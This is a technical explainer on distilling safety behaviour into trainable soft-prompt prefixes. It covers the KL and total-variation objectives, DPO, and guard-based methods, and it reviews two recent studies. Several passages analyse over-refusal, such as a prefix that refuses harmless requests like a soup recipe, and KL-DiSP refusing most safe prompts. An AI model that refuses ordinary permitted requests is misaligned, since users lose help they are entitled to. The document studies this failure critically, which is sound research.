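# Distilling safety behaviour from a reference model into a small trainable prefix

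## What a trainable prefix is and what it is asked to copy

A trainable prefix, or soft prompt, is a short sequence of vectors placed before a language model's input. An optimiser adjusts these vectors to change the model's answers in a desired way, without changing the model itself. Around 2021, researchers began using prefixes to adapt one large model to many tasks. More recently, they have used them to correct safety failings. If a model writes toxic text or agrees to help with a crime, a prefix can push its answers towards those of a safer model.

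Most of the direct evidence on safety prefixes comes from two studies. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes of fifty vectors to reduce toxic text, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests in models of seven to thirteen billion parameters. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) mostly used a hundred vectors, in models of one to three billion parameters, small enough for a phone.

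The base model is the one with the failings, and its weights never change. The reference model is the safer model or system whose behaviour the prefix should reproduce. The base model running with its prefix is the patched model. In the Qualcomm work, the reference is a guarded system in which a second model, the guard, checks each finished answer and replaces it with a fixed refusal if it looks unsafe.

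### Tokens, embeddings and a frozen model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses a table to replace each token with a vector called an embedding. All embeddings in a model have the same length, called the model's width. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about 6.7 billion parameters, has a width of 4,096. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B), and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The model uses the last position's final vector to compute a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

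Earlier text changes the model's probabilities for the next token. In an example from *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), putting "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" far more likely. A written instruction such as "Generate safe responses" works the same way, but it has to be made of real tokens, and searching over combinations of tokens is hard because there is no continuous path from one token to another.

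Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. An input of n tokens enters the model as a table of n embeddings, one per row. The method adds ℓ rows of trainable numbers at the top, and the model processes all ℓ + n rows. Training the prefix involves comparing the model's output with the wanted output, using backpropagation to find how each number in the added rows affected the error, and adjusting those numbers to reduce it. The model's own weights are frozen, meaning that training does not update them. The trained rows have the same shape as word embeddings but need not match any word.

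### Other places to put the trained numbers

The prefix of Lester and colleagues acts only at the input, so the model itself computes the values that later tokens attend to at each layer. Li and Liang developed a layer-wise prefix at about the same time, which supplies those values directly as trained vectors in the attention of every layer.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves the input unchanged and adds a correction to the model's weight matrices. For a matrix W of size d × k, the correction is a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is the adapter's rank. With d = k = 4,096 and a rank of 1, the correction has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs at its original speed.

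A steering vector acts in the middle of the network. It shifts the residual stream, the representation that one layer passes to the next, along a chosen direction while the weights stay fixed (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) requires no training. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other at some layer, scales the difference and adds it to that layer's input on later runs. Alfarra and colleagues instead learned the vector by gradient descent and added it after layer 13 to compare it with their prefixes.

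An input-level prefix changes only the model's input, whereas LoRA adapters and steering vectors change the computation itself. Lester and colleagues drew the same contrast, but with an older kind of adapter.

In early work, acting only at the input sometimes hurt performance considerably. Li and Liang had GPT-2 write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. On BLEU, a score for overlap with human-written text, the layer-wise prefix reached 69.7, and the best input-only version reached 62.2. Lester and colleagues found that this weakness faded as models grew, and on an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, input-level prefixes matched full training on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. The results of Hu and colleagues on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fit that pattern less well. Their input-level prefix came within a point of full training at judging whether one sentence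 follows from another (88.6% against 89.5%), but fell more than ten points short at writing database queries (63.1% against 73.8%). The query result is the more worrying precedent for a safety prefix, which has to shape whole answers, though refusals are much more formulaic than database queries.

### Counting the parameters

The number of parameters in an input-level prefix is its length times the model's width. Fifty vectors for Llama-2-7B contain 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, about 0.003% of the model. A hundred vectors for Llama-3.2-3B, whose width is 3,072, contain 307,200, or about 0.01%.

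(Alfarra and colleagues describe their hundred vectors as "a few thousand parameters". That must be a slip, since a single vector at that width already has about three thousand. They also needed LoRA adapters of rank 2 or 3 to match the prefix in size, and adapters of that rank across a whole model run to hundreds of thousands of numbers.)

The other methods, worked out for the same 7-billion-parameter model, compare as follows.

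| Method | Where it acts | Trainable numbers in Llama-2-7B | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Residual stream, at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| Input-level prefix, 50 vectors | Before the input embeddings | 204,800 | 0.003% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 1, on all weight matrices in the layers | Inside the weights | about 2.5 million | 0.04% |
| Layer-wise prefix, 50 positions | Attention of all 32 layers | about 6.6 million | 0.1% |

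The layer-wise figure counts one vector per position per layer, following Hu and colleagues. Attention uses two vectors for each position, a key and a value, so storing both separately would double the figure.

These counts measure how much one has to train and store. They are a much weaker guide to how much the prefix can change the model's behaviour, because the frozen weights process the prefix along with the rest of the input, and its effects reach every layer and every later token. A one-line written instruction takes up even less space and can change an answer completely.

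### Distillation and two measures of mismatch

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's whole next-token distribution, which carries more information than the single token the teacher picked. This requires a measure of how much the two models' distributions differ, and two such measures are relevant here.

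Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a distribution q predicts samples from a distribution p. The formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)], summed over all outcomes x. Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request with probability 0.9 and answers it with probability 0.1, while the patched model refuses with probability 0.6 and answers with probability 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. It would be zero only if the two models assigned the same probabilities.

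Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. In the same example it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so on any yes-or-no test of the answers, the two models' pass rates on that request can't differ by more than 30 percentage points.

The two measures can rank prefixes differently. If a different prefix makes the patched model refuse with probability 0.999, total variation distance drops to 0.099, so by that measure the new prefix is a much closer copy. But KL divergence rises to about 0.367, because the reference answers one time in ten and the patched model only one time in a thousand. KL divergence heavily penalizes a copy for almost never doing something the original sometimes does.

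### From a written prompt to a safer model

Researchers at Anthropic used KL divergence for this kind of copying in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt of about 4,600 words consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and it made their models' text less toxic. But it took up space in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once, and required computation on every run. Training the model on the prompt's text would not have had the same effect as putting the prompt in the context window. For example, a model predicts 64 after reading the list 1, 2, …, 63, but training it on that list does not make it predict 64 when the list is absent.

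Their solution, context distillation, was to train the model to give the same next-token distributions without the prompt as it would have given with the prompt. They ran their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, with the prompt. At each position they stored the probabilities of the fifty most likely tokens and grouped all other tokens into a fifty-first category. They then trained models of all sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt. The distilled models reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did, but human raters slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it about 53% of the time.

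*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) trains a soft prompt while keeping the model's weights frozen, whereas context distillation changes the weights. The soft prompt is a few vectors trained to minimise the KL divergence between GPT-2's output distributions given a long written prompt and given the vectors. Under heavy compression, the soft prompt preserved the gist of the written prompt better than its details.

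A safety prefix takes one more step. The target is no longer the same model with better instructions but a different model, or a model plus a guard. Arif and colleagues write the ideal goal as finding the prefix P that minimises, on average over prompts x,

KL( reference(· | x) ‖ base(· | P, x) ).

If the prefix is trained to copy the base model reading a written prompt, a perfect prefix certainly exists, because the embeddings of the prompt's own words would work. The only open question is how much shorter the prefix can be. That guarantee is lost when the target is another model, since there may be no input that makes the base model behave like it. Only experiments can show whether a good enough prefix exists.

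The formula also requires the reference's token probabilities, which are often unavailable. Arif and colleagues therefore trained on the reference's written answers. Alfarra and colleagues could use the probabilities directly because they had access to both halves of their guarded system.

### Why not just use the safer model?

If a safer model already exists, the obvious thing is to deploy it. Arif and colleagues give three situations in which that is awkward.

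One case is the small or badly connected device. They report a prefix file of 4.71 MB, against roughly 13 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The 204,800 numbers would fill only about 0.8 MB at 32 bits each, so the file presumably holds other things too. Its size is a strong reason to send a prefix instead of a whole new model, but hardly a reason to prefer it to a small LoRA adapter, since a rank-1 adapter for the same model would take about 5 MB at 16 bits per number. For Alfarra and colleagues, the constraint is memory and speed on a phone. A guard is a second language model that has to fit alongside the first, and it delays the response because it needs the full answer before judging it.

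Providers may also run many models at once, of various sizes and families, and would rather not maintain a safety-trained version of each. A single reference model can generate the answers used to train prefixes for all of them. Each base model still needs its own training run, because prefixes don't transfer easily between models, even though Arif and colleagues call them portable. Vectors 4,096 numbers long can't go in front of a model whose width is 3,072, and even when the widths match, the same vector may have different meanings in the two models.

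In the remaining case, the reference model is available only through an interface that takes prompts and returns text. Its owner may not share the weights, or the licence may forbid passing them on. The returned text is enough to train a prefix. Training also requires the base model's weights, because the gradient has to pass back through all of that model's layers. To use the trained prefix, one needs a way to feed the base model vectors as well as words.

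### Safe, or faithful?

The goal of copying a safer model combines safety and faithfulness, and a patched model can achieve one without the other. Safety here means how rarely the patched model produces harmful output, and faithfulness means how closely it matches all of the reference model's behaviour, including on the harmless requests that make up most ordinary use.

Faithfulness provides some safety. If the total variation distance between the patched model and the reference is small on a given prompt, the patched model can't be much more harmful there than the reference is. A good copy will also inherit the reference's failings. A safe model isn't necessarily faithful, though. A prefix that makes the base model refuse every request, including one for a soup recipe, is perfectly safe, but on the soup recipe the model's distance from any sensible reference is close to 1.

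The usual safety scores can't detect this, because the model that refuses to discuss soup would get full marks on them. Arif and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that draw an answer judged unsafe. The main score in the Qualcomm study is the share of answers that a larger guard model rates as safe.

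## Training the prefix on the reference model's written answers

Arif and colleagues call their trained prefix a safety policy patch. Because an answer is a sequence of tokens, the KL divergence that the patch should ideally minimise is a sum over positions:

KL( R(· | x) ‖ B(· | P, x) ) = E Σₜ KL( R(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ B(· | P, x, y₍<ₜ₎) )

R is the reference, B is the base model, P is the prefix, and x is the prompt. E is the average over the reference's answers y, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before position t. Since the reference's token probabilities are often unavailable, Arif and colleagues train the prefix in two stages that mostly need only written answers. The prefix first learns to reproduce the reference's answers, then learns to favour them over the base model's.

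Training can still target the ideal objective without the reference's token probabilities. If the reference samples each token of its answers from its full distribution, the average of −log B(y | P, x) over those answers equals the KL divergence plus the reference's own entropy, which doesn't depend on the prefix. Making enough sampled answers more likely can therefore minimise the ideal objective. This is noisier than using the probabilities, because each sample gives only one token per position instead of the full distribution. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that supervised training reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches that of the training answers. The gap between the patch's stated goal and its actual training therefore comes mainly from which answers Arif and colleagues train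 on, and from the second stage.

### Starting from a written instruction

Arif and colleagues copy the starting values of the fifty trainable vectors from the embeddings of a short instruction. For toxicity, the instruction is "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses." For gender bias, it is "Generate fair and unbiased responses", and for harmful requests, it is a sentence about refusing them.

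On Llama-2-7B, the toxicity patch had a safety rate of 0.82 when training started from the instruction and 0.34 when it started from random values. The safety rate is the share of prompts for which none of five sampled continuations is toxic. The gaps were smaller for the other two risks, which were measured with comparable scores. Bias scored 1.00 against 0.84 on the same model, and harmful requests scored 0.98 against 0.94 on Mistral-7B.

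The instruction achieves little without training. Llama-2-7B had a safety rate of about 0.08 on its own and 0.17 with a written safety prompt, so most of the 0.82 comes from the optimisation. Arif and colleagues think the instruction starts the prefix in a region that already encodes the right intent. They may be right, but any ordinary sentence would start the prefix among vectors the model learned to process in training, which random values don't. They compared only the instruction and random values. Starting from an irrelevant sentence would show whether the instruction's meaning matters or any text would do.

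### Stage one: reproducing the answers

The first stage is ordinary supervised training, except that only the prefix changes. The loss is

L₁(P) = −E Σₜ log B( ŷₜ | P, x, ŷ₍<ₜ₎ )

where ŷ is the reference's greedy answer to the prompt x. In greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same answer. The loss is low when the patched model gives each token of that answer a high probability.

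The settings differ between the three risks:

| | Toxic text | Gender bias | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 1,079 text openings known to draw toxic continuations | 1,000 openings meant to bring up people's occupations | Harmful requests from the LLM-LAT dataset |
| Stage one learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Stage one epochs | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Stage two epochs | 20 | 3 | 3 |

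An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the prefix. For toxicity, the learning rate in stage two is 0.000005, which is 1/600 of the rate in stage one, so the second stage makes small corrections to a prefix that the first stage has largely formed.

(The account of the bias patch is not entirely consistent. It describes the stage-one data as greedy answers but also as the low-bias answers selected for stage two, and those came from drawing five answers per prompt.)

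### What greedy answers leave out

Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request with probability 0.55 and gives a cautious answer with probability 0.45. If all refusals start with the same token and no cautious answer does, greedy decoding produces a refusal every time. The training data then include no cautious answers to that request.

Now suppose the prefix learns to refuse with probability 0.99 and to answer with probability 0.01. By the stage-one loss, it is nearly perfect. Its divergence from the reference is

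0.55 ln(0.55/0.99) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.01) ≈ −0.323 + 1.713 = 1.39 nats,

a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The total variation distance is 0.44. More training makes the copy worse: as the probability of answering approaches zero, the stage-one loss keeps falling while the divergence from the reference grows without limit. A hundred sampled answers would have contained about 45 cautious ones, and the same loss applied to them would have pulled the prefix back towards 0.55.

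Greedy decoding can also err towards answering. If the reference has three ways to begin a refusal, with probabilities 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, and one way to begin a cautious answer, with probability 0.45, greedy decoding produces the cautious answer. The prefix would then learn never to refuse a request that the reference refuses 55% of the time.

How much this matters depends on how much the reference model's answers vary. If it refuses a request 99.9% of the time, training on its greedy answer loses almost nothing, and this may often be the case for blatantly harmful requests. The loss is greatest on borderline requests, where a good reference model is most likely to vary its answers. The patched model may also lose variety unrelated to safety, because a piece of text can have many reasonable continuations and greedy decoding keeps only one.

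### Stage two: preferring the safer answer

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human preferences. The older approach trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward while limiting its KL divergence from the starting model. DPO optimizes the same objective with a single loss computed directly on pairs of answers.

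Each pair consists of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt. Here the preferred answer comes from the safer reference and the rejected one from the unpatched base model. The loss is

L₂(P) = −E log σ( β [ log( B(y_w | P, x) / A(y_w | x) ) − log( B(y_l | P, x) / A(y_l | x) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A is a fixed model that serves as the starting line. The DPO literature calls it the reference model, but "anchor" avoids confusion with the safer model that the prefix copies. The expression in square brackets is the margin, which measures how far the patched model has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the anchor. The loss falls as the margin grows. The number β, which Arif and colleagues usually set to 0.1, scales the margin.

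For toxicity, they draw 25 answers per prompt from each model and score them with the Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. The preferred answer is the reference model's least toxic one. They keep a pair only if the preferred answer scores at most 0.5 and the rejected answer scores more than 0.3 higher. A pair scoring 0.45 and 0.80 passes, even though the preferred answer is still somewhat toxic. A pair scoring 0.10 and 0.35 fails because the gap is too small, and one scoring 0.55 and 0.95 fails because the preferred answer is too toxic.

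The other two patches use different filters. For bias, the score is the average of two quantities: the share of sentences that contain gendered words, and the difference between the probabilities the model gives to female and male words. The scores of the two answers in a pair must differ by at least 0.1. Calculating the second quantity requires the reference's token probabilities, not just its written answers. For harmful requests, a pair is kept only if Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, rates the preferred answer safe and the rejected answer unsafe.

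These filters give a clear training signal, but they move the target further from the reference's ordinary behaviour. The least toxic of 25 independent draws has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of falling in the reference's least toxic tenth of outputs. The second stage therefore trains the prefix to favour the reference's best behaviour over its typical behaviour, which may help explain why some patched models end up less toxic than their reference. The margin filter also discards prompts on which the two models are about equally toxic, so the second stage provides no information about other differences between them on those prompts. In the harmful-request experiment, every training prompt is harmful, so neither loss would rise if the prefix also made the model refuse harmless requests.

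The same tools filter the training pairs and grade the results. Perspective scores toxicity, and Llama Guard 3 judges whether answers are harmful. A prefix could therefore score better partly because it has learned the quirks of these tools.

### Why one stage was not enough

Arif and colleagues trained toxicity prefixes with each stage alone and with both together. Supervised training alone left the text fluent but almost as toxic as the base model's. DPO alone made the text less toxic, but perplexity rose sharply, a sign that the text was degenerating. Using both stages reduced toxicity and kept perplexity near that of the reference.

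Copying a safer model's answers does surprisingly little for safety. One reason may be that the stage-one data contain only acceptable text. Training on them makes that text more likely but doesn't specifically penalise toxic text, so a toxic continuation can remain fairly likely. The toxicity tests are sensitive to this because they draw five continuations per prompt and record the worst. A model that writes something toxic one time in five would do so at least once on 67% of prompts.

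DPO supplies the missing contrast, but its loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the safe answer by 5 and that of the toxic answer by 20. The margin rises by 15, and with β = 0.1 the loss on a pair that started at a margin of zero falls from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the model has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be gibberish. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found that DPO tended to lower token probabilities overall. Starting from a prefix that already writes fluent answers presumably makes such a collapse less likely, especially if the adjustments are very small.

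Arif and colleagues support this account with preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. This accuracy was about 50% after supervised training, no better than guessing, and rose only during DPO. I put less weight on that figure than on the toxicity scores.

One can rank answers by the model's plain probabilities or by how far those probabilities have shifted from the anchor's. Liu and colleagues found that DPO with β = 0.1 raised the score of a model based on Mistral-7B from 7.57 to 14.03 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions. Yet ranking by plain probability was right only 49.5% of the time, while ranking by the shift was right 71.8% of the time. A model can therefore improve even when ranking by its plain probabilities is right only about half the time.

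### Which model serves as the anchor

The first version of the paper used the safer reference as the anchor A, and the revision uses the unpatched base model. The standard choice is instead the model after supervised training, which Rafailov and colleagues use and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes. Here that would be the base model with its stage-one prefix.

The choice of anchor affects what access the method needs, because DPO requires the anchor's probability for both written answers. If the anchor is the reference model, it has to provide those probabilities, but the method is designed for references that return only text. With the base model as the anchor, one can compute everything locally.

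Measuring the margin from the reference instead of the base model also changes what counts as success. Suppose the base model gives its own toxic answer a log-probability 10 higher than the safe one, and the reference gives the safe answer a log-probability 30 higher than the toxic one. A patched model that gives both answers equal probability has made some progress. Its margin is +10 measured from the base model, and with β = 0.1 its loss is 0.31. Measured from the reference, its margin is −30 and its loss is 3.05. Even a patched model that matches the reference exactly has a margin of zero by the second measure and a loss of 0.69, so training would keep pushing it past the reference.

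Chen and colleagues' work makes it possible to calculate how far. They use the same kind of pairs, with answers from the target preferred and the model's own answers rejected, and the model's starting version as anchor. They prove that the best possible result of one round is proportional to

B(y | x) · ( R(y | x) / B(y | x) )^(1/β).

This equals the reference when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, which greatly exaggerates every difference between the two models. If the reference is the anchor instead, then by the same argument the first factor becomes R(y | x), and the result overshoots at every finite β.

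Take the reference that refuses 55% of the time, and suppose the base model refuses the same request 30% of the time. Treating all other answers as one alternative, the best possible result would refuse this often:

| β | Base model as anchor | Reference as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 85% |
| 1 | 55% | 78% |

These figures assume that the pairs are unfiltered, that training reaches its optimum and that the model can represent the result. None of these assumptions holds for a fifty-vector prefix trained on filtered pairs with tiny adjustments, so the table shows the optimum that the loss pushes the prefix towards, not the prefix's final position. Still, at β = 0.1 that optimum is well beyond the reference under either anchor.

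Chen and colleagues repeat their procedure, each time replacing the rejected answers with new ones from the latest model, and show that a model can stay at the target once it matches it. Arif and colleagues run a single round with fixed pairs. Extra rounds would not automatically fix the overshoot, because with β = 0.1 each fully optimised round would reverse the sign of the remaining log-probability error and make it nine times as large.

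The toxicity results for the patched models and the results for each value of β are identical in both versions of the paper. The revision therefore probably corrects the description of the anchor without changing the training behind those results. If so, the experiments used one anchor throughout, most likely the base model.

### The effect of β

Arif and colleagues tried three values of β for the toxicity patch. Toxicity here is the average score of the worst of five continuations.

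| β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
| 0.7 | slightly lower still | above 14 |

They regard 0.3 as the best compromise, although their main experiments use 0.1. Moving from 0.1 to 0.3 halves toxicity and raises perplexity by about a fifth.

In the patch experiments, larger values of β moved the model furthest from its original behaviour, which is the opposite of the usual trend. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a larger β in DPO normally keeps the trained model closer to its anchor. Liu and colleagues observed this normal pattern in a model based on Llama-2-7B. As they lowered β from 0.1 to 0.02, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 9.38 to 10.46. The score fell to 7.86 at 0.01, and the model degenerated at 0.005. Arif and colleagues describe β as the strength of the preference signal,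 which fits their results but not the standard meaning of β.

If the anchor were the safer reference model, that wouldn't easily explain the reversal. A larger β would then keep the patched model closer to the reference, but the reference for Llama-2-7B has a toxicity of 0.31, and the patched model's toxicity at β = 0.3 is far below that.

A more likely explanation is that training stops long before the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss contains β as a factor. A larger β can therefore cause larger updates early in training, even though it would cause a smaller total change if training ran to the end. With a learning rate of 0.000005, the prefix may never leave that early phase. This is only a guess, since optimisers such as Adam rescale their gradients, which would cancel much of the effect. Training for longer at each value of β would test the explanation,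 because the trend should eventually reverse if it is right.

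## Training the prefix to match a guarded system

With a guarded system running on one's own computers, training can use the base model's probabilities and the guard's scores instead of written answers alone. Alfarra and colleagues, who presented their study at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, built two training losses from these numbers. TV-DiSP aims for a small total variation distance between the patched model and the guarded system, and KL-DiSP aims for a small KL divergence. (DiSP stands for distillation via soft prompts.)

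### What the guarded system outputs

The base model answers a prompt x with the text y with probability B(y | x). The guard then gives the answer a score g(y), its estimate of the probability that the answer is safe. In the system that Alfarra and colleagues define, the user receives the answer with probability g(y) and a fixed refusal otherwise. An ordinary answer therefore reaches the user with probability

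R(y | x) = B(y | x) · g(y),

and the refusal takes up all the probability that the guard blocks:

R(refusal | x) = Σ B(y | x) · (1 − g(y)), summed over all answers y.

(This ignores the small chance that the base model writes the refusal sentence itself.)

Suppose the base model gives a harmless answer with probability 0.7 and a harmful one with probability 0.3, and the guard scores them 0.95 and 0.1. The guarded system then gives the harmless answer with probability 0.665, the harmful one with probability 0.03 and the refusal with probability 0.305.

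The formula describes a guard that acts at random. It blocks an answer with a score of 0.9 one time in ten, whereas a guard with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would always let it through. A prefix that copied the formula perfectly would therefore refuse some requests that the threshold guard would never block.

### What a small distance would guarantee

The theorem in the Qualcomm paper concerns any function φ that gives each output a value between −1 and 1. For a given prompt,

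| average of φ under the guarded system − average of φ under the patched model | ≤ 2 · TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two output distributions. The proof is short. Total variation distance is half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute difference in probability. Each output adds at most its own difference to the gap in averages, so the gap can't exceed the full sum, which is 2 · TV.

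A yes-or-no test such as "is this answer safe?" has values 0 and 1, so the factor of two disappears and the gap in pass rates is at most the distance.

KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which limits the gap in averages to at most √(2 · KL). But the divergence is measured over whole answers, so it adds up over tokens. A mismatch of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, and the inequality then only bounds the distance by 1, which is true of any two distributions. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 would require a divergence of at most 0.005 nats for the entire answer.

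### The training algorithm

TV-DiSP trains the prefix as follows:

1. Initialise the prefix and fix the refusal sentence, "Sorry, I cannot help with this matter."
2. Draw a prompt x from the training set and have the base model, without the prefix, write one answer y.
3. Run the guard on the prompt and answer to get the score g.
4. Put the prefix in front of the prompt and compute ℓ(y), the log-probability that the patched model gives to the answer y.
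5. Compute ℓ(refusal), the log-probability that the patched model gives to the refusal sentence.
6. Compute the loss −g · min(0, ℓ(y) − log g) − (1 − g) · min(0, ℓ(refusal) − log(1 − g)).
7. Adjust the prefix to reduce the loss, using the Adam optimiser, and return to step 2.

KL-DiSP changes only step 6. The training set needs no labels, because the guard's output determines how strongly each example trains the prefix towards the answer or the refusal. In the main experiments, Alfarra and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 1B as the guard and trained on 10,000 prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset, using each prompt once. The loss levelled off after about 200 iterations.

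After training, the guard is no longer needed. With 512 tokens of context, the prefix raises the computation per token by about 9% for both Llama models. Adding the guard instead raises it by 114% for the 1-billion-parameter model but only 39% for the 3-billion-parameter one, so the saving shrinks as the base model grows.

### What separates the two losses

Only one part of the KL divergence depends on the prefix: −Σ R(r | x) log q(r), where q(r) is the probability that the patched model gives to output r. Substituting the formulas for R turns the KL loss into

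−E [ g · ℓ(y) + (1 − g) · ℓ(refusal) ] + constant,

where E is the average over the base model's answers. Up to constants, this is the TV-DiSP loss without the two min operations. Both losses weight the answer by the guard's score and the refusal by one minus that score. The min operations cap each part, so that the TV-DiSP loss stops rewarding a higher probability once that probability has reached its target.

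The cap on the answer rarely matters. For a 100-token answer with a score of 0.9, the patched model would have to give the tokens an average probability of about 0.999 to reach the cap. The refusal's cap is easy to reach because the refusal is one short fixed sentence.

If every answer to a prompt scores 0.9, the refusal's target is 0.1. The table gives the net push on the log-odds of refusing such a prompt, assuming that a more likely refusal makes all other answers less likely in proportion. A positive number means training makes refusal more likely.

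| Current probability of refusing | Net push, KL loss | Net push, TV-DiSP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.099 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.45 |

Below 0.1 the two losses are identical. Just above it, the TV-DiSP loss no longer pushes towards refusal, so its pull back towards answering is about ten times as strong. Both losses are lowest at exactly 0.1.

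The KL and TV-DiSP losses can be lowest at different refusal rates when the base model's answers to a prompt get different scores. If half the answers score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the guarded system refuses half the time, and the KL loss is lowest at that rate. The TV-DiSP loss is lowest at a refusal rate of 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, because the cap stops the answers that scored 0.9 from pushing the prefix towards refusal. So the capped loss has a slightly wrong target even for a prefix that could represent anything.

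A three-point difference is far too small to explain why KL-DiSP refused harmless requests much more often than TV-DiSP in the experiments. The training process may explain it instead. Every example pushes towards the same refusal sentence, while the pushes towards answering are spread over thousands of different texts. Training can therefore easily make refusal too likely, and the cap limits this effect. Tracking the refusal probability on harmless prompts during training would test this explanation.

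### How much of the guarantee survives

The theorem would be valuable if training made the total variation distance small. But Alfarra and colleagues don't minimise that distance directly, because computing it would require adding up probabilities over all possible answers. They start from an upper bound that compares the patched model with one sampled answer at a time:

TV ≤ 1 − E [ min( q(y), g(y) ) + min( q(refusal), 1 − g(y) ) ].

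Once the base model has written a response y, the guarded system can output only y or the refusal. The bound measures how well the patched model matches this pair of outputs, averaged over y, so it is extremely loose whenever a prompt has many good answers.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers and the guard gives each a score of 1. A perfect copy writes each answer with probability 0.001, so its true distance from the guarded system is 0. But the overlap on any one sampled answer is only 0.001, so the bound is 0.999. If a prefix instead made the model write the same one of those answers every time, the true distance and the bound would both be 0.999.

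The bound can even be lower for the worse copy. If there are two safe answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a perfect copy has a true distance of 0 but a bound of 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. If a copy always gives the more likely answer, its true distance and its bound are both 0.40.

The bound is also nearly the same for a perfect copy as for a model that refuses every time. With 1,000 equally likely answers that each score 0.99, it is 0.989 for the copy and 0.990 for the model that refuses.

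Replacing probabilities with log-probabilities, as in step 6 of the algorithm, fixes much of this problem. In the two-answer example, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the patched model gives the answers the correct probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. However, it is a good training loss because it resembles KL divergence, so TV-DiSP is best understood as KL distillation with a cap on refusals.

The logarithmic loss still gives an upper bound on the total variation distance (TV), because Jensen's inequality implies TV ≤ 1 − e^(−loss). For the perfect copy with 1,000 answers, the loss is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the bound is again 0.999. Real prompts usually have far more than 1,000 possible answers, so in practice a low training loss guarantees almost nothing about the distance.

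The remaining option is to estimate the distance after training, but the study reports no such estimate. The estimate would also have to cover the prompts for which a guarantee is wanted, because the theorem applies to one prompt at a time. Even a tiny distance on BeaverTails would guarantee nothing on a different set of harmful requests.

The theorem is more useful in reverse, since any measured difference in behaviour sets a minimum for the distance. KL-DiSP refused 84.6% of 2,000 safe requests and the guarded system refused 35.9%, so their average distance on those requests is at least 0.487. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence is at least 0.47 nats. The KL loss is lowest when the patched model matches the guarded system exactly, and this prefix ended far from that match. Either the optimiser failed to find a better prefix or a hundred vectors can't represent one, so the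 gap doesn't come from using KL divergence as the target.

### Rival objectives

Alfarra and colleagues also trained prefixes with objectives that don't copy the guarded system. They used 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and tested them on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The score is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 8B rates as safe. The 1-billion-parameter model scores 71% alone and 99% with the guard.

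| Objective | What training rewards | Result on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Predicting the next token of the training data | Small gain at low learning rates, lower safety at high ones |
| REINFORCE | A high guard score | Marginal gain |
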